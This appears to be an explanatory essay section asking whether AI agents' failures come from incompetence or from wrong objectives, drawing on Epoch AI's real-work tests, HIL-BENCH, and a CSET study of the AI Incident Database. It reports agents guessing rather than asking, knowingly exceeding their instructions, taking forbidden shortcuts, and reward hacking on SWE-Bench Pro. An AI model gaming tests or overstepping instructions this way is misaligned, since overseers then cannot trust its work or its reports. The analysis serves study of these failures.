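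The research group Epoch AI ran a very different test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

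The models had trouble identifying the most important findings, which looks like a competence failure. They also tended to accept their first attempt and to prefer their own work to better work by people. These tendencies are harder to classify, because a model may be unable to recognise a weak draft, or its training may have rewarded finished answers more than careful revision. Epoch's results support the claim that failures return when tasks get harder, but not all of these failures are clearly failures of competence.

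#### Knowing when to ask

A similar ambiguity affects agents that receive incomplete instructions. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took software and database tasks that good models could usually complete and removed three to five essential pieces of information from each. An agent could recover the missing information by asking a simulated human the right questions.

When given all the information, the models completed 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves when to ask for missing information, they completed only 4% to 24%. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3% because it usually failed to find out what the tasks required.

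Failing to notice missing information is a competence failure, but an agent that notices and guesses anyway may have learned that guessing is rewarded. Trinh and colleagues point out that most benchmarks score a lucky guess the same as asking a careful question, much as tests of factual knowledge reward chatbots for guessing.

They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for asking relevant questions and avoiding useless ones. It got better at asking questions and at completing tasks. This improvement required a different reward rather than a larger model, which suggests that part of the original fault lay in the objective. But the training may also have taught the model to recognise gaps it had previously missed, so "mixed failure, potential" is a reasonable label for the group.

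### Does more capability mean more harm?

On a related question, Hoffmann concludes in her October 2025 CSET study of the AI Incident Database that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". She argues that how people design, test and use a system matters more. Her main evidence is the number of incidents that involved simple, single-purpose systems.

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and made incorrect calculations for more than 19% of the people in the programme. The state and the supplier discovered the errors only when a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The algorithm was not an advanced model, so a rule that applied only to the most powerful models would not have prevented the harm.

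The examples show that weak systems can do serious damage, but they do not establish that capability and harm are weakly correlated, because Hoffmann did not score each system's capability or count how often people used it. Simple algorithms had been making decisions about welfare, credit and policing for years before capable agents existed, so they had far more opportunity to appear in the records.

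Her claim is also about how much harm systems cause, not which kind of failure causes it. Two systems could cause equal harm, one by miscalculating hours of care and the other by skilfully pursuing the wrong measure. Most of the evidence that capable agents knowingly exceed their instructions appeared after she wrote.

Scaling mainly affects the newest models, while incident databases also cover traffic cameras, hiring software and benefit calculators. Even a large shift in how frontier models fail could make little difference to the mix in a database where most entries concern other systems.

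### From laboratory rates to incident records

A laboratory rate also leaves out several steps between a model's behaviour and a database entry. Testers often choose tasks that offer a way to cheat, whereas many ordinary tasks do not. Most cheating on a benchmark harms nobody, so the AI Incident Database would exclude it. In real use, a person may notice the problem or a safeguard may block the action before it causes harm, and any harm that does occur still has to be reported.

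Agents that take most of the rule-breaking shortcuts they encounter can still cause most of their incidents through incompetence. Suppose a company's agents perform a million tasks, and 1% of the tasks offer such a shortcut. The agents take 70% of those shortcuts, or 7,000, and also make 50,000 ordinary errors. If one in every 1,000 failures of either kind causes harm, wrong objectives cause 7 incidents and incompetence causes 50.

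The company then retrains its agents, and they take only 10% of the shortcuts. Incidents from wrong objectives fall from 7 to 1, and their share of the total falls from 12% to 2%. But if journalists report only one incident in ten, the database gains about six entries before the retraining and five after it, a difference too small to reveal the sevenfold drop in incidents from wrong objectives.

The same problem could hide a deterioration. If reward hacking on SWE-Bench Pro really tripled between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, the increase might not appear in the public records, especially if most of the cheating produced working code.

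Developers could connect the two kinds of evidence by auditing a random sample of real tasks with the methods that Luo and colleagues applied to benchmarks. They would need to record how often a task offered a forbidden shortcut, how often the agent took it, and whether anyone was harmed. They would also have to count ordinary errors in the same sample, because they could not tell from the rate of cheating alone whether the mix had changed.
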